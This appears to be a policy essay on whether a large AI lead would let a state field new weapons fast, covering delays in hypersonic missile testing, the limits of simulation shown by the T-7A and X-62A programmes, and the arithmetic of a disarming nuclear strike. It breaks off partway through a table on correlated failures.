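The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) uses a scramjet, a jet engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The missile's first flight test slipped from 2024 to 2025 and then to 2026, according to Aaj Tak's *अमेरिका ने ऑस्ट्रेलिया में किया HACM हाइपरसोनिक क्रूज मिसाइल का परीक्षण*. To save time, the programme cut its planned flights from seven to five and began checking parts before it had finished the design. Officials still told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin". In October 2026, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported the missile's first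 release, over an Australian range, in *First Release Of USAF’s New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened*. According to Aaj Tak, it was unclear whether the missile then flew under its own power.

The programme had told GAO that it needed at least the first three flights to help decide whether to buy HACM in quantity, a decision the Air Force planned to make by the end of 2026. The Air Force must now either postpone that decision or make it with less evidence than it wanted. Even five successes in five flights would show only that the missile is at least 63 per cent reliable. The Air Force has already gone ahead with a different hypersonic missile, the AGM-183A. Harper (2026) reports in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program* that it awarded a $694 million production contract for the AGM-183A in October 2026.

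### Waiting for something to test, and somewhere to test it

Lavelle's claim that test facilities would become a bottleneck is plausible, but his Modern War Institute article gives no figures for how long programmes wait for a wind tunnel or a test range.

The waits that GAO and DOT&E record in these missile programmes are mostly for the equipment and facilities needed for testing. Officials say that funding cuts left the Army and Navy's hypersonic programme with fewer test missiles than planned, and that spares could have filled some of the gaps after the failed tests. The new nuclear cruise missile lost four months largely because the old aircraft that support its flight tests were often out of service. The Navy can't test its hypersonic missile from a submarine until it has the first suitable boat, expected in fiscal year 2029, and an underwater launch facility, expected a year later.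 DOT&E's *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)* puts the full operational evaluation after 2030. Even if an AI system produced a perfect version of this missile tomorrow, the Navy would still have to wait for the submarine before it could test a launch from one.

The Pentagon is trying to raise the rate of hypersonic flight tests mainly through the Multi-Service Advanced Capability Hypersonic Test Bed, or MACH-TB. The program pays commercial launch companies to fly experiments, as a cheaper step between ground tests and flights of a complete weapon. Its largest contract, announced in ASDNews' *Kratos Receives $1.45Bn MACH-TB 2.0 Contract Award* (2025), is worth up to $1.45 billion over five years if the government takes every option. The goal is up to 50 flights a year, according to AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*.

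In January 2026 the programme's managers announced an award to two companies, Stratolaunch and Varda, to develop test vehicles that can be recovered and flown again (NSTXL's *MACH-TB 2.0 Program Award to Explore Reusable & Recoverable Hypersonics Testing*, 2026). Single-use vehicles may also get cheaper. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has launched a three-metre scramjet demonstrator with a fully 3D-printed airframe, and expects printing to make many more test vehicles available (DIU's *Cassowary Vex Mission Success*).

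The programme aims for fifty flights a year, but even if it reaches that number, they will not be fifty tests of one missile. Flying a sample of heat shield shows whether the material survives, but does not add to the number of complete missiles that have hit a target. The flights should be most useful early in a missile's development, when they could catch a fault before it ruins a $67 million test.

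### The Pentagon's operational test office

A government in a hurry can also decide to test less, or to check its tests less closely. In the United States, DOT&E, which Congress established in 1983, guards against this. The military services run the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests, observes some of the tests and reports the results to Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within a week. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. The number of posts later rose to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and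 173 the year after, although some were removed because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. It oversees only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that stopping work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff think troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened.

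Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and he has defended the broader push for speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some force because troops waiting for a new weapon are also at risk. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding while weakening independent oversight.

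The hypersonic programmes suggest that a smaller test office would save only a modest amount of time. Most of their recorded delays came from failed flights, missing test missiles and unfinished ships, which a smaller office would not prevent. Operational testing also doesn't always delay a weapon's use. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* began its second deployment in June 2025, but the Navy does not expect to finish the ship's initial operational tests until February 2028, more than ten years after delivery. GAO objects that faults found so late could require expensive changes to carriers already in service.

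A leader could field a weapon first and test it afterwards, which weakens the claim that the need for physical tests would cause delay. It would have the weapon sooner but know less about whether it works, which matters a great deal if it plans to use the weapon to coerce a powerful rival.

### Which delays money can remove

Much of the delay in these programmes comes from a shortage of test equipment and facilities. A rich government could order spare missiles, build a second underwater launch facility, reserve aircraft for testing and run trials in parallel. In June 2025 the Navy studied whether it could test its hypersonic warhead by firing it from a large gun at realistic targets, which would cost less than using a rocket sled or a whole missile.

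Money helps much less when each trial depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a missile needs six rounds of testing, and each round takes two months to build and fly the missile and two months to analyse the results and change the design. Testing would take two years. Flying ten missiles in each round would provide far more evidence but save no time. An AI system that did the analysis and redesign in a day would cut the total to about a year. If it also predicted half the faults, so that three rounds were enough, testing would take about six months. In this example intelligence saves more time than money does, but each round still needs two months for building and flying.

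Reordering tests can help too. The Air Force had planned to make Sentinel's first flight from a silo in March 2028. It now plans to fly five missiles from an above-ground pad first, starting in 2027, to learn sooner how they perform. The first launch from a silo has moved to 2030. GAO has pressed the Pentagon to make testing in general more iterative and to involve testers earlier. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on the subject.

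Ageing is harder to speed up. Solid rocket propellant can crack or change chemically over years in storage. Engineers can heat samples to make the reactions faster, but then they have to assume that heat causes the same damage as time. Metal fatigue is somewhat easier to test, because a rig can bend a wing day and night and reproduce the stress of a lifetime of flights much faster than an air force could fly them, though this still takes time. These limits wouldn't hold back a state that expected its advantage to matter within two years, because it wouldn't need proof that its weapons would still work in twenty.

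### Testing cheap weapons in bulk

Hypersonic missiles are close to the worst case for the formula, since each trial destroys something that costs as much as an airliner. Cheap weapons are easier to test. If a drone costs $1,000, for example, 230 trials would use up $230,000 worth of drones, and a team flying ten a day would finish in just over three weeks. It could then change the design and repeat the trials the next month. A leader in AI might therefore prefer weapons that are easy to test, even if each one is less impressive.

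Some companies hope to bring hypersonic missiles closer to this model. The start-up Castelion designed its Blackbeard missile for large-scale production at a comparatively low price, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Military Advances Hypersonic Development*. In September 2026 a Navy fighter carried one in flight without releasing it, and the Navy planned to have an early operational capability before the end of the year. Blackbeard is not yet proven to be both cheap and good, but if it succeeds, the next generation of hypersonic missiles could be flight-tested far more than twice a year.

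Armed forces can also test weapons by using them. The US Army has placed two of its new air-defence radars on Guam before they reach initial operational capability, due in 2027, and will use feedback from the soldiers there in upgrades. In a war, every shot tests a weapon with real crews against a real enemy, and Ukraine's drone makers have improved their designs this way. But a state can learn from combat only if it is already fighting, and its rival would learn what the new weapon does from the first few hundred shots, while the leader was still finding out how well it works.

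## How far simulation can replace physical tests

Testing weapons in a computer would avoid most of these delays. Engineers could simulate ten thousand missile firings overnight at almost no cost, without occupying a test range or using up rocket motors. If they could trust the results, a state with far better AI might need only a handful of real firings before it could rely on a new weapon.

### The case for simulation

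A conventional simulation divides the air around a missile, or the metal inside it, into millions of small cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how each cell affects its neighbours in small time steps. Engineers can vary the wind, the temperature or the thickness of a part and run thousands of cases in parallel, whereas a shot on a range covers only one combination of conditions. They can also simulate failures that would be too dangerous to try with a pilot on board, such as losing an engine just after take-off.

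A single detailed calculation can occupy a supercomputer for days, which is the main drawback of traditional simulation. A learned physics model avoids this by predicting the outcome directly from the starting conditions, without calculating the steps in between. The model is a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, and engineers train it on measurements or the results of many traditional simulations. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a weather model of this kind, whose developers report that it runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. At that rate, a calculation that used to take a month would take about a minute. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the complex simulations used for conventional and nuclear weapons, and estimate that faster hardware alone would not have produced such a gain until 2045.

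Another example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Between 1994 and 2016, the best accuracy for the most complex proteins in an international competition rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. On that trend, researchers would not have matched AlphaFold's results, which are nearly indistinguishable from experimental measurements, until the 2070s. For many proteins, researchers can now use a learned model instead of slow laboratory work.

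Both models had a great deal of data behind them, but nobody has comparable data on a weapon that does not exist yet. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and forecasters can check a weather model against new weather every day.

Simulation can also help engineers choose which physical tests to run. Suppose two models of a missile's heat shield both match every measurement up to five times the speed of sound, but at eight times the speed of sound one predicts a temperature of 2,000°C and the other 2,600°C. A single test at the higher speed would probably show which model is right, while another hundred at the lower speed would not. An AI system that built thousands of rival models and looked for the conditions where their predictions differed most could learn much more from each test than a programme working through a fixed list, and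 only a few physical tests would then be needed.

### Validation

Validating a simulation against physical measurements is most convincing when its designers have not already used those measurements to adjust it. Validation is needed even when the software solves its equations correctly, because they may be the wrong equations. The War Zone's *Inside T-7 Red Hawk Test Operations At Edwards AFB* describes a typical example. Boeing built one airframe of its T-7A training jet purely for ground tests and fitted it with many instruments. Engineers could then compare the real structure with the digital model and check that each aircraft would last for 8,000 flight hours.

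Running an unvalidated model more often does not make it more accurate. Suppose engineers want to predict how far from its target a missile will land on average. Let b be the error built into the model, s the random variation between simulated runs, and N the number of runs. The typical error of the prediction is

√(b² + s²/N)

If a simulation's fixed error, b, is 30 metres and its random error, s, is 100 metres, a single run has a typical error of about 104 metres. Averaging ten thousand runs reduces the random error to one metre, but the total error is still about 30 metres. Only a measurement of the real missile, or of something close enough to it, can reveal the fixed error.

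A model is most trustworthy near the conditions in which engineers have checked it. Air resistance, for example, changes fairly gradually at low speeds but rises steeply near the speed of sound. A neural network trained only on slow flights could match all of them almost perfectly and still predict far too little resistance for a fast one.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the same weakness in FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They retrained the model on weather records with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.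 In this experiment, the model could carry knowledge between regions but could not extend what it had learned from weak storms to much stronger ones.

Conventional simulations are somewhat more reliable than learned models outside their tested range, because they use laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold everywhere. Designers can build such laws into learned models too. But both kinds of model also rely on approximations for processes such as turbulence and cracking, and engineers usually adjust these approximations to fit past measurements. A network trained on a conventional simulation's output runs much faster than the simulation but also reproduces its errors.

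Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, made a similar point in 2023. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering Revolution*, he said engineers have less confidence in their models when a design goes beyond what they have done before, and gave hypersonic weapons as an example. Will Roper, a former Air Force acquisition chief and leading enthusiast for digital design, agreed that such designs raise the question of whether to trust the underlying models.

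### How a trusted model reduces the number of trials

The reliability formula in the last section requires 22 straight successes to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. It doesn't account for anything engineers knew before the first shot. With a validated model, engineers can include that knowledge in the estimate.

Suppose a simulation predicts that a missile will work 99 per cent of the time. If the model has missed something important, the real figure is lower. Let R be the missile's reliability if the model is wrong. Each successful flight then multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by R/0.99, so after n successes in a row

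odds that the model is wrong = starting odds × (R/0.99)ⁿ

The table shows how many successes in a row would reduce the chance that the model is wrong to 10 per cent or less. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Trust in the model before any flight | Missile works 60% of the time if the model is wrong | Missile works 85% of the time if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 flights | 6 flights |
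| 20% | 8 flights | 24 flights |

With a well-validated model, two to six flights might be enough. For a new kind of weapon, where engineers have little reason to trust the model beforehand, they could need up to 24, about the same as with no model. The table also shows that serious faults are easier to rule out than modest ones, because a missile that fails 40 per cent of the time will soon fail in testing.

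In practice, engineers learn more from a flight than whether it succeeded, because instruments record temperatures, pressures and vibrations throughout, and they can compare each of these with the model's prediction. A missile may hit its target while its fins run 200 degrees hotter than predicted, which would show that the model is wrong even though the flight succeeded. These measurements should further reduce the number of flights needed. But the calculation depends heavily on how much the engineers trust the model before testing, and a programme under pressure to deliver has an obvious reason to set that trust too high.

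### The nuclear stockpile

The American nuclear stockpile is the best evidence that simulation can replace full tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, and none since. It maintains its warheads through a programme called stockpile stewardship. Technicians take some warheads apart each year to check for ageing. Scientists set off mock warheads in which another metal replaces the plutonium, and photograph the implosion with powerful X-rays. In subcritical experiments underground in Nevada, explosives compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The lasers of the National Ignition Facility in California briefly produce temperatures and pressures similar to those in a nuclear explosion.

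Scientists combine these results in supercomputer models and check the models against the records of the old tests. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on whether the warheads are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume explosive testing, which it has managed without for over three decades.

The laboratories' task is easier in one respect than designing a new weapon. They start with a warhead design that worked, and ask whether age or a replacement part has changed it enough to matter. Slightly older plutonium is still close to the conditions covered by the test data. Even without explosive tests, though, the programme is slow, because the laboratories still have to make and qualify the parts. Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

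American designers also stay close to tested designs when they develop new warheads. The W93, a planned warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is officially a new weapon, but its nuclear parts draw on designs that the United States has already tested. China has carried out only about 45 nuclear tests. Better AI could help its scientists learn more from the data from those tests, but it could not supply measurements from tests that China never ran. China would have to steal American records or run more tests to get those measurements.

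A new weapon doesn't always need a full test. When the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, it had never exploded one of that type. The designers thought that firing one piece of uranium into another was simple enough to trust. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested it in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. A leader in AI might likewise skip the full test of a weapon if the physics is simple and engineers can check each part separately.

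American policy on testing has become less certain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Such tests fit within stockpile stewardship. If the United States did return to explosive tests, other countries might follow, and those with the fewest past tests would probably learn the most.

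### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk is a more useful guide to new designs. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab developed this two-seat jet to replace the US Air Force's trainers from the 1960s, and both Boeing and the Air Force presented it as a triumph of digital design. *Computer screen to first flight in three years*, by a Boeing writer (Jackson, 2020), reported that the aircraft went from computer design to first flight in 36 months, with 80 per cent fewer assembly hours and half the usual time for software development. The Air Force was to receive its first aircraft in 2023 and begin using them in 2024.

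Digital design seems to have worked best in manufacturing. Suppliers drill fastener holes so precisely that workers no longer have to drill tens of thousands by hand on each aircraft. Aviation Week reports that workers joined the fuselage sections in 30 minutes instead of the usual 24 hours. The broader claim of 80 per cent fewer assembly hours comes from Boeing and covers only test aircraft, so it may not hold for hundreds of production jets.

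The model also predicted ordinary flight well. Dan Draeger, a Boeing test pilot, said the jet flew just as it had in the simulator, with "no surprises". But Boeing was then about to begin a further phase of tests at high angles of attack, in which the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle and the flow becomes harder to predict. The T-7A has to be highly manoeuvrable at an angle of attack of 25 degrees.

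There, the wings could rock dangerously from side to side. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) traces the problem to unexpected airflow, which was worst at low speeds. An engineer on the programme told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models can easily predict how an aircraft will behave in these conditions. Engineers fixed the wing rock in 2021, according to Defense News (2023). Eden, writing in an aerospace testing magazine, says that a software change was enough. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021) argues that the digital approach still helped, because the company already had two jets in the air and so found the problem early. That is a good argument for fast design, but it still took test flights to reveal the fault.

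The escape system caused more trouble. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy so that the seat can pass through. Early tests suggested that the blast would cause concussion in more than 20 per cent of ejections, while the Air Force allows only 5 per cent. Officials and the contractor told GAO that there were little test data and few methods for judging how a blast in a closed cockpit injures the brain. A simulation could calculate the blast pressure, but it could not reliably predict the risk of concussion from it unless someone had measured how the two are related.

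In February 2023 the Air Force tested a cord with less explosive, and the pressure fell significantly. That test came more than 15 months after the previous one, partly because the Air Force and Boeing disagreed about how to apply the injury standard. By late 2025 the programme had completed 17 of the 22 dynamic tests the escape system needed, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

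Other problems were more basic. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) reports that the aircraft cannot yet fly in the rain, because its outside panels don't seal properly and water could get in. Testers had to tape up the aircraft for trials in a climate laboratory. The physics of leaks is well understood, but a simulation won't show this leak if its digital model assumes that every panel fits perfectly.

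Kendall concluded in 2023 that digital design had been "over-hyped". In Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023), he says that for an unfamiliar design, "Having digital doesn't give you better knowledge about how it's going to work." He estimated that digital tools save roughly 20 per cent of a programme's cost and time, but admitted that he had struggled to get good data. That saving would cut a little over two years from GAO's average of 11 years.

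Much of the T-7A's delay had nothing to do with simulation, though. In 2023, GAO called the programme nearly ten years late, measured against a 2010 plan to start development in 2012. The Air Force did not award the contract until September 2018, after delays over funding and priorities, so about six of the ten years of delay came before development officially began. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew only 42 per cent of its 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems.

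The T-7A's digital effort was also less complete than the publicity suggested. GAO found in 2026 that the programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital twin, a virtual copy that engineers keep up to date with data from the real aircraft. A person with direct knowledge of the programme told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had "no digital anything" for the T-7A. Rodney Stevens, who oversees the Air Force's training aircraft, disagrees and says that digital tools sped up design and helped predict results. The T-7A is therefore better evidence of the limits of an early, partial attempt at digital engineering than of the best that simulation could do.

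The Air Force approved early production in May 2026 without waiting for tests at high angles of attack to finish (Jackson 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production*). The previous plan had set a deadline of December 2023 for that decision. The Air Force expects to have 14 aircraft ready for training in autumn 2027 and new pilots flying them from spring 2028. GAO expects most developmental testing to finish by April 2028 and the lower-priority parts by May 2029. DOT&E puts the decision on full-rate production in fiscal year 2029. Stevens said in July 2026 that delays to full-rate production should not hold up the early aircraft (McDonald 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk full-rate production delays will not affect LRIP timeline*).

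DOT&E will not use data from the two original prototypes in its final evaluation because they differ substantially from the later test aircraft. If flights of earlier versions of an aircraft cannot count towards that evaluation, a simulation of an aircraft that nobody has flown should count for less.

### The X-62A

Improving the software on an existing aircraft is much easier, as the X-62A shows. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can control it and make it imitate other aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, used it to test whether AI that had learned in simulation could fly a real fighter in close combat.

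An early version of the AI beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, according to The Washington Times (2024), although its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme went from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. In December 2022 the developers loaded their software into that aircraft, the X-62A, which carried a safety pilot.

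The aircraft made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when it flew against a human pilot in another F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over this period, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the engineers reprogrammed the AI almost every day during the tests.

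The X-62A's safety system made this pace possible. An official on a related Air Force programme, quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the team could fly an AI pilot, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. Using an existing full-size aircraft also let DARPA skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, according to Defence Connect. By contrast, the T-7A's engineers needed more than 15 months between one ejection test and the next.

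The gap between simulation and flight seems to have been manageable. Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Airforce Technology that the early flights had no major issues but did show "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say how large the differences were. The 100,000 changed lines of code don't measure them either, because engineers also change software to add features or safety rules, and one small correction can affect many lines.

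The tests show that AI trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter at close quarters, but not that it would win a battle. The aircraft used simulated weapons, and neither DARPA nor the Air Force has said who won the fights against the human pilot. The F-16 was also much easier to simulate than a new aircraft would be, because air forces have flown it since the 1970s and know its behaviour very well. Training an AI pilot for a completely new aircraft would first require a good model of how it flies, and the T-7A's wing rock suggests that engineers might have to fly the aircraft to get that model.

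This result is encouraging for a state with a lead in AI. If the computers and sensors in its existing weapons were good enough, the state could improve the weapons' software, check each version in a few flights and load it onto the whole fleet. The physical tests would take months rather than a decade.

### What a far more capable AI could add

Much of the T-7A's delay came from a shortage of analysis that AI could supply. GAO lists additional engineering analysis and slow software work among the main reasons for the recent delays. Breaking Defense reports that, according to an internal presentation from March 2026, a backlog of analysis had left too few test points ready to fly. An AI that cleared the backlog overnight would have let the same aircraft do more useful flying. It might also have flagged the decision to coil the explosive cord directly above the pilot's head, which an independent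 study later found concentrated the blast in the most sensitive part of the cockpit.

Far better AI would also make good models cheaper. The Navy's hypersonic missile programme planned a digital twin of the whole system, but because of cost and time it is now building twins of only the main components. If AI could build and update whole-system twins cheaply, every programme might have one. Kendall's 20 per cent is an estimate of what human engineers were saving with the tools of 2023, so it is a poor guide to what a superhuman designer could save.

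A superintelligence may be able to solve some problems by calculating from the basic laws of physics, which scientists already know very well. But the equations for turbulent air, though known, are impractical to solve exactly in many cases. The number of cells needed to follow every swirl grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, increases with the size and speed of the object. By this standard textbook estimate, a tenfold increase in Re requires almost 180 times as many cells, and the time steps have to become shorter too. AI might well find better approximations than people have, but it would still need measurements to find where they stop working.

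Even an exact calculation needs the right starting facts. Nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone how many tiny cracks there are in a particular batch of rocket propellant, how badly a panel fits, or how much pressure gives a pilot concussion. An enemy's choice of jamming signal is even harder to predict. If the existing data fit two answers equally well, a cleverer analyst can design an experiment to find out which is right, but someone still has to carry it out.

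That experiment may not have to be a full flight test. Engineers could measure the cracks in a laboratory, spray water at the panel, or heat a small piece of the heat shield, all of which are faster than firing a missile. If better AI could identify which facts mattered most, a few days of such work could replace many flights. Effects that appear only when the whole weapon operates at full speed remain hard to test in pieces. For example, heat bends a fin, which changes the airflow, which changes the heating.

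There is very little direct evidence on how large these gains would be. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) find that the case for AI speeding up science is getting stronger, but that there are "very few measurements" of its effect. They cite the goal of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They contrast it with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI could slow science down by making better predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. A weapons programme could make the same mistake if its model predicted the results of familiar tests so well that officials cancelled the unfamiliar ones.

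Simulation weakens the claim that physical tests are irreplaceable, but much more for some weapons than for others. For new software or a modest change to a known missile, good AI and a validated model might remove most of the test flights. For a weapon that depends on an effect nobody has used before, they would probably reduce the number of rounds of testing but not remove the first few, because the leader would have to build and test at least a few weapons before it knew how far to trust its models. A leader in a hurry could therefore choose weapons close to what it already has, though rivals would find them easier to understand.

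## A disarming strike on a nuclear power, which cannot be tested

A state can usually check its simulations by firing a few real missiles, but it cannot fully test a disarming first strike without launching the attack. If the attack fails, the rival still has nuclear weapons and a strong reason to use them.

The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader would face this problem with the rivals it most wanted to overpower. Even if it could beat their armies, it would not have a decisive military advantage if they could still destroy its cities.

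### Why a second-strike capability matters so much

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the real nuclear revolution was the end of this constraint. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

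States protect their second-strike capability by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles around on large trucks. Submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that they are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

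An attacker could overcome a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all its weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles fired in return. AI might help with all three, but cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

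Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that even if AI can't overcome a rival's nuclear forces, the country leading in AI could win wars over places where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race to China, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. China would have a large military advantage, but not a decisive one.

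### Too expensive rather than impossible

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible, but that it has always cost too much on the necessary scale, so cost has protected nuclear deterrence more than physics has. An attacker would have to stop the rival from launching its missiles while the attack was on its way, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survived, all at once. It would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

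That would change if the cost of military hardware fell tenfold by the mid-2030s, as he forecasts. A state with a large AI lead could then afford satellites to search for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to track the submarines, and orbiting interceptors to stop missiles that survived the strike. He also expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads to reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

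All of this is hardware, so the leader would still have to build, test and launch it. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By his figures, the United States now has 44, all on the ground, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. He estimates that a state would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival once its AI lead was large enough. That is far less than GAO's 11-year average for a single major American programme, and this plan needs several such programmes to succeed together. Pimpale accepts that the pace of experiments would eventually limit even infinitely capable AI.

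The United States has already started work on some of this without superhuman AI. It plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028. The Trump administration expects to take three years to build Golden Dome, a missile defence that includes interceptors in space. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate generous, and says that even three years would give a rival time to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

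### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise an extra weapon divided by what the other side spent on it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, which favours the side building missiles. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1 and favours the side building interceptors. These prices are Pimpale's illustrations, not estimates for real weapons.

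But cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. With a tenfold reduction, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the cost ratio would be 1.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. At a success rate of 55 per cent, the leader would have to fire four at each missile to reduce the chance that all of them miss to about 4 per cent, assuming independent failures. A defence based in orbit needs many more interceptors, because at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 to be sure of stopping a single North Korean missile. If North Korea launched two together from the same area, the number would roughly double.

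The table gives the ratio for a $1 million missile. A ratio above 1 favours the side building missiles.

| Price of an interceptor (illustration) | 1 needed per missile | 4 needed per missile | 1,600 needed per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 40 | 16,000 |
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 1,600 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 160 |

The last column is the worst case for the leader. If the rival's missiles are far apart, interceptors that cannot reach one launch site may be able to reach another. Pimpale also expects the interceptors to stop only the few missiles left after a first strike. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, a constellation of 100,000 could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough if the first strike went well, although according to the essay, missiles faster than North Korea's would require many times more interceptors.

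An American missile defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not one the size of Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Winter-Levy. If the tenfold fall in cost that Pimpale forecasts applied to the whole system, it would cost $350 billion, or $17.5 billion a year, which a superpower could afford. His forecast therefore makes defence against a small nuclear power look plausible. Against a large one, the leader would also have to deal with decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. If the leader cannot tell decoys from warheads, the rival can make it use up a $100,000 interceptor on a decoy that costs less.

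### Twelve submarines

Even if the leader could afford everything on Pimpale's list, it would not know whether the plan would work. Fearon accepts that AI could greatly improve sensors and the analysis of their data, but he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test. He contrasts such an attack with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but can be watched working every day.

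To see how demanding the task is, suppose a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. This is an invented figure, and a very favourable one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 12 is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or about 54 per cent. In most of the other cases one submarine survives. Winter-Levy says that a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one survivor could do enormous damage.

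The table shows how the chance of complete success changes with the number of targets. A rival with both mobile launchers and submarines could easily present a hundred targets.

| Chance of destroying each target (illustration) | All of 12 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Aiming two weapons at each submarine would raise the chance of destroying all 12 from 54 to 97 per cent, if the two failed independently. But the second weapon would not help if the attacker had the submarine's location wrong.

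A mistake of that kind could easily affect several submarines at once. For example, if the rival has found a way to fool the attacker's sensors, it will probably use that method across its whole fleet. The failures would then be correlated, which changes the result a good deal, even if the average chance for each submarine is still 95 per cent.

| How failures happen (illustration) | All 12 destroyed | If the attack fails |
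|---|---|---|
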